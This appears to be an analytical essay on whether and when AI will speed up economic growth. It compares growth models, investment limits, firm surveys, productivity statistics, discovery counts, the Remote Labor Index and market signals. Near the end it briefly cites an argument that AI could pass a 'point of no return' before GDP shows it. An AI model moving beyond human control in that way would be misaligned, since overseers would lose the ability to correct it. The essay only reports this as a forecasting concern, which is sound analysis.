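Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". This condition matters more than the 5%. When some tasks are hard to replace, the economy can escape the limit only by automating the remaining tasks before they become too scarce. The simulation's date therefore depends on a forecast of how quickly AI learns the jobs it cannot yet do, and so again on broad capabilities.

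Investors must also respond as the model assumes. Epoch AI's similar model, GATE, predicted economic growth of 23% in 2027 under its default settings. *AI and explosive growth redux*, also from Epoch AI, calls that forecast extremely unlikely and lists forces that the defaults leave out. AI developers cannot capture all the value of their research, so they invest less than would be best for everyone. Investors hold back because they don't know how much work AI will automate. Workers take time to move between jobs. All three forces would delay explosive growth, but none rules it out.

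### Jones's slow explosion

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also thinks automating intelligence could speed up growth, but he expects this to happen slowly because the vast majority of the weak links that limit output must be removed first. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electric light, antibiotics, aircraft and the internet arrived. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet information technology's share of the American economy has stayed between 3% and 4.5% since the mid-1980s, according to Jones's slides for a talk in May. Computing became so cheap that the growth in its quantity hardly raised its share of spending.

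His numbers come from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which begins with an extreme question. How much richer would people be if machines could do some set of tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost? If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Labour receives about two thirds, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for cognitive work, the kind that someone could do remotely on a computer. The formula gives these gains in GDP:

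| Elasticity between tasks | Unlimited free software | Unlimited free cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. At that value, even free and unlimited machine work on 95% of tasks would make output only 3.6 times as large.

Coding tools are unlikely to transform the economy just by making software cheaper. If firms deliver 30% more software, and software is 2% of GDP, the direct result is a one-time gain of about 0.6% of GDP. Anything larger has to come from what people do with the software, such as designing drugs or running factories differently.

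The 19% figure is less solid because it leaves out what happens to the people who used to do the cognitive work. If all of them could move to the remaining jobs and do them equally well, the labour available for those jobs would double, and the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. Accountants can't quickly become electricians, so the true gain over a decade or so probably lies between the two figures. The gain would also keep growing as firms invested their extra income.

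Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over both production and research, and each new idea speeds up automation. In American private business since 1950, machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If AI continues that pattern, growth in the simulation reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points. If the whole economy behaved like that, growth would pass 6% by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040, and income would become infinite before 2060.

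Both versions change a great deal if some tasks always need people, such as Jones and Tonetti's examples of helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth speeds up for decades and then falls to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year. In the slower version, nobody could tell from the next 75 years of growth figures which of these futures was coming.

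The historical estimates behind these forecasts are fragile. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation actually went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The draft is also preliminary, and the highest growth rate marked on the computer-industry chart rose from 9.6% in March to 13.0% in Jones's May slides.

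Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes what the weak links will be. The blogger expects that after 2030 most of them will involve things like energy, not human labour, and that robots are held back mainly by ordinary hardware engineering. Care for dementia patients may still need people, but building more robots, chip factories and power stations does not depend on it. Industrial capacity could also grow much faster than GDP. If an economy produced a thousand times as many machines, they could become cheap and spending could shift to whatever stayed scarce, so GDP would grow much less. Bayesian Investor may therefore be right about industrial capacity and Jones about GDP.

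The two models are more alike than their headline results suggest. In both, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, and growth explodes if machines can eventually do every essential task. Jones and Tonetti base the speed of this process on seventy years of past automation, while Davidson and colleagues base it on recent trends in AI. The best reason to rely on the longer record is that no technology since 1870 has raised growth for long, while the best reason to rely on recent trends is that no earlier technology could learn new tasks this quickly.

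### Running out of GDP

The economic loop can also work against AI progress. AI companies' spending grows several-fold each year, while the economy grows by a few per cent. Unless AI makes everyone much richer, growth in that spending must eventually slow toward the economy's rate. Halperin, who co-wrote the explosive-growth paper, is preparing an article, cited by Cunningham and colleagues as *Running out of GDP: Straight lines to long timelines*, on the possibility that AI investment will hit this limit.

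The limit on AI investment is fairly close. Capital spending by the five big technology companies already exceeds 2% of American GDP and is more than doubling each year. At that pace it would pass 20% in about three years, the share that Jones and Tonetti assume for investment of every kind. The companies can delay the limit somewhat by borrowing abroad and building in other countries. But no country has put all its investment into one industry, and doing so would take money from housing, roads and everything else.

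By Genewein and colleagues' figures, effective compute would grow about 4.6-fold a year instead of elevenfold if spending on compute could grow no faster than an economy growing 2% a year. Algorithmic progress might slow as well, since its biggest gains have depended on larger training runs. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* expects the roughly fivefold annual growth in compute to slow within two years.

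AI would have to contribute far more to GDP for the loop through the economy to sustain itself. If investment is a steady share of output, each doubling of the compute used for training must eventually double the output that pays for it. Suppose, generously, that AI caused all of a 1.3-point rise in annual productivity growth, roughly the increase that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates for the United States in 2025. The Epoch index rose 14 points that year, so each point would correspond to about 0.09% of GDP. Doubling compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, which would raise GDP by about 0.4%, far short of the 100% required.

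Doubling the compute has a much larger effect on a single AI company, raising its revenue by 56% if revenue grows fourfold a year and better models cause all of that growth. AI companies can therefore grow explosively while the wider economy barely responds. This growth can last as long as the companies are taking money from other industries or from investors. As they become a large part of the economy, their growth depends more and more on the 0.4%, which would have to rise enormously to sustain it.

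Political opposition to data centres has so far been a much smaller constraint than this limit, though it gets more attention. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opponents stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. The five technology companies spend that much in about five weeks.

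### What firms and national statistics show

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives for their 2026 working paper *Firm data on AI*. According to Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. If both forecasts are right, their firms will need roughly 0.6% less labour.

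Reports of programmers doubling their speed make these answers look more surprising than they are. Suppose programmers make up 5% of a firm's staff and AI makes them 1.5 times as productive. The firm saves a third of their time, or about 1.7% of its labour. Spread over three years, and mixed with changes in prices, customers and staff, that is too little for most executives to notice. Most of those three years also came before the agents of 2026. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI had not transformed ordinary firms by the beginning of the year, but it can't show much about the effects of current models.

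The executives' forecast, a little under half a percentage point a year, is close to what economists expected before agents arrived. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that put the figure at 0.7.

National figures look more encouraging. Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4%. He and his colleagues had also found that hiring for junior roles fell by roughly 16% in the fields most exposed to AI, which is consistent with firms giving entry-level work to AI. Martha Gimbel, another economist, urged caution. One good year is weak evidence because productivity growth fluctuates from year to year, and output per worker can rise simply because firms stop hiring and work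 their existing staff harder.

Data centre construction makes growth figures even harder to interpret. Spending on it counts toward GDP as soon as it happens, whether or not the AI proves useful. If the five companies' spending more than doubled over the first nine months of 2026, as it did in the third quarter, the increase came to about 1.2% of GDP. Imported chips offset part of that increase. Even so, building AI could easily be enough on its own to make economic growth look healthier for a year or two.

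International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) cites economists Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, who argue that national accounts may also understate AI's contribution when it takes the form of better quality or saved time. If a lawyer uses AI to write a clearer contract for the same fee, measured output doesn't change. Some of the biggest benefits may never appear in GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, suggests that better health could matter more to people than faster growth.

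The post from the law and economics centre also describes the productivity J-curve, a pattern named by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. A new technology can at first leave measured productivity flat or lower it, because firms spend time on changes that don't yet show up as output. Suppose 100 people produce 100 units a year, and five of them spend a year rebuilding the firm's procedures around AI. Output falls to 95. If the new procedures work, output might then rise to 115, and measured productivity would jump by 21%. The J-curve is a reasonable account of past technologies. But people who expect large gains from AI can also use it to explain away any disappointing number, so it is informative only if someone says in advance when productivity should rise.

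### Discoveries and paid projects

Broad acceleration should appear in research before it appears in income. In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected public counts of discoveries over time and checked whether any had begun to rise faster, treating January 2026 as the date when AI's effect might start to show. Discoveries of software security flaws had accelerated sharply. Mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, though they are harder to count objectively. Improvements in the efficiency of algorithms had not accelerated dramatically.

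If AI research were pulling ahead of everything else, algorithmic efficiency should have sped up first, because it is the clearest example of a narrow capability. But some progress may be hidden, since METR points out that AI companies may be making discoveries they don't publish, and better training methods are what a company would keep secret. The mathematics finding may already be too low, because the study came out in August, before OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

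The security result is less welcome than a rise in cures or new materials. A faster search finds more of a limited supply of existing flaws, and someone has to repair each one. The result also fits a warning in Jones's essay that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, since an attacker has to break only one part of a system that needs every part to work.

There is much less sign of acceleration in science in general. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, analysed papers and abstracts from a large online archive of preprints. The number of papers grew fastest in AI itself, where titles and abstracts have also become more alike since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and errors in mathematical proofs did not become rarer. Each researcher appeared on more papers, but mostly because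 papers now have more co-authors. These counts could miss a few very important discoveries, and Brand wrote in June, so they don't cover anything later. They are still hard to reconcile with any claim that AI has already made scientists in general several times as productive.

The Remote Labor Index points the other way. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test whether AI agents can do freelance projects that clients had paid for. Human judges decide whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each met it on about 21%.

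This is the best evidence that AI's broad capabilities are growing quickly. The projects are paid work, nobody designed them for automatic grading, and the score rose from one in forty to two in five in 13 months. The explosion Davidson and colleagues describe depends on a pace of this kind. But each project comes with a brief and a defined product, so the index doesn't measure the work of finding out what a client needs. The company that sells the model also reported the top score.

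A 41% success rate saves a client less than 41% of the cost. Suppose a professional charges $600, and an attempt by AI costs $70, including the client's time to check it. The client must still pay the professional in the 59% of cases where the AI fails, so the average cost is $424, a saving of 29%. Many clients save less because they can't judge the work themselves. Jobs also consist of many tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since AI would soon read scans better. Jones notes in his slides that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

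### Which figures would move first

Prices should react before output does, because buyers pay for what they expect. The most direct signal is the price of computing. In the spring, Todd estimated that an Nvidia H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. Each AI worker would then cost 20 cents an hour, compared with roughly $50 for a typical white-collar worker in the United States. He guesses that all the world's chips could do the work of only about 100 million people. If AI could replace office workers one for one, employers would compete for that limited supply, and the price of a chip would rise far above $2. Todd noted a rise of 30% in the spring, but matching even one worker's hourly wage would take a twenty-fivefold rise. A price that low is strong evidence that AI workers are still not a close substitute for people in most jobs.

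In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines*, Halperin discusses a broader signal, long-term interest rates. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and firms that expect fast growth want to borrow more. With common parameter values, the usual textbook formula implies that a credible prospect of 10% growth instead of 2% would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates by about eight percentage points. A small rise would prove little, because investors may be wrong about AI and government borrowing also moves interest rates. A rise of several points in long-term real rates would be hard to explain without expectations of much faster growth.

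After prices, the effect should appear in work that clients buy by the project, such as freelance programming, translation and design. Pay for these jobs should fall and the number of completed projects should rise, perhaps within months of a better model's release. Productivity in industries that employ many office workers would rise over the following few years, as firms reorganise. If the Remote Labor Index keeps rising but none of these changes appear, the cause would have to be slow adoption or the parts of a job that the index doesn't measure.

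Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that GDP growth speeds up only some time after AI acquires the abilities that cause the speedup, so a forecaster who waits for the growth figures will learn of the change late. In the worst case, AI could pass a point of no return before GDP growth sped up.

The delay also depends on the size of the effect. Suppose ordinary fluctuations move annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points in a typical year. A lasting rise of two points would then be distinguishable from chance after two or three years, and a rise of one point after about nine. A rise of half a point would take about 36 years. The surveyed executives expect a rise of about that size, and Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario reaches it only around 2075.
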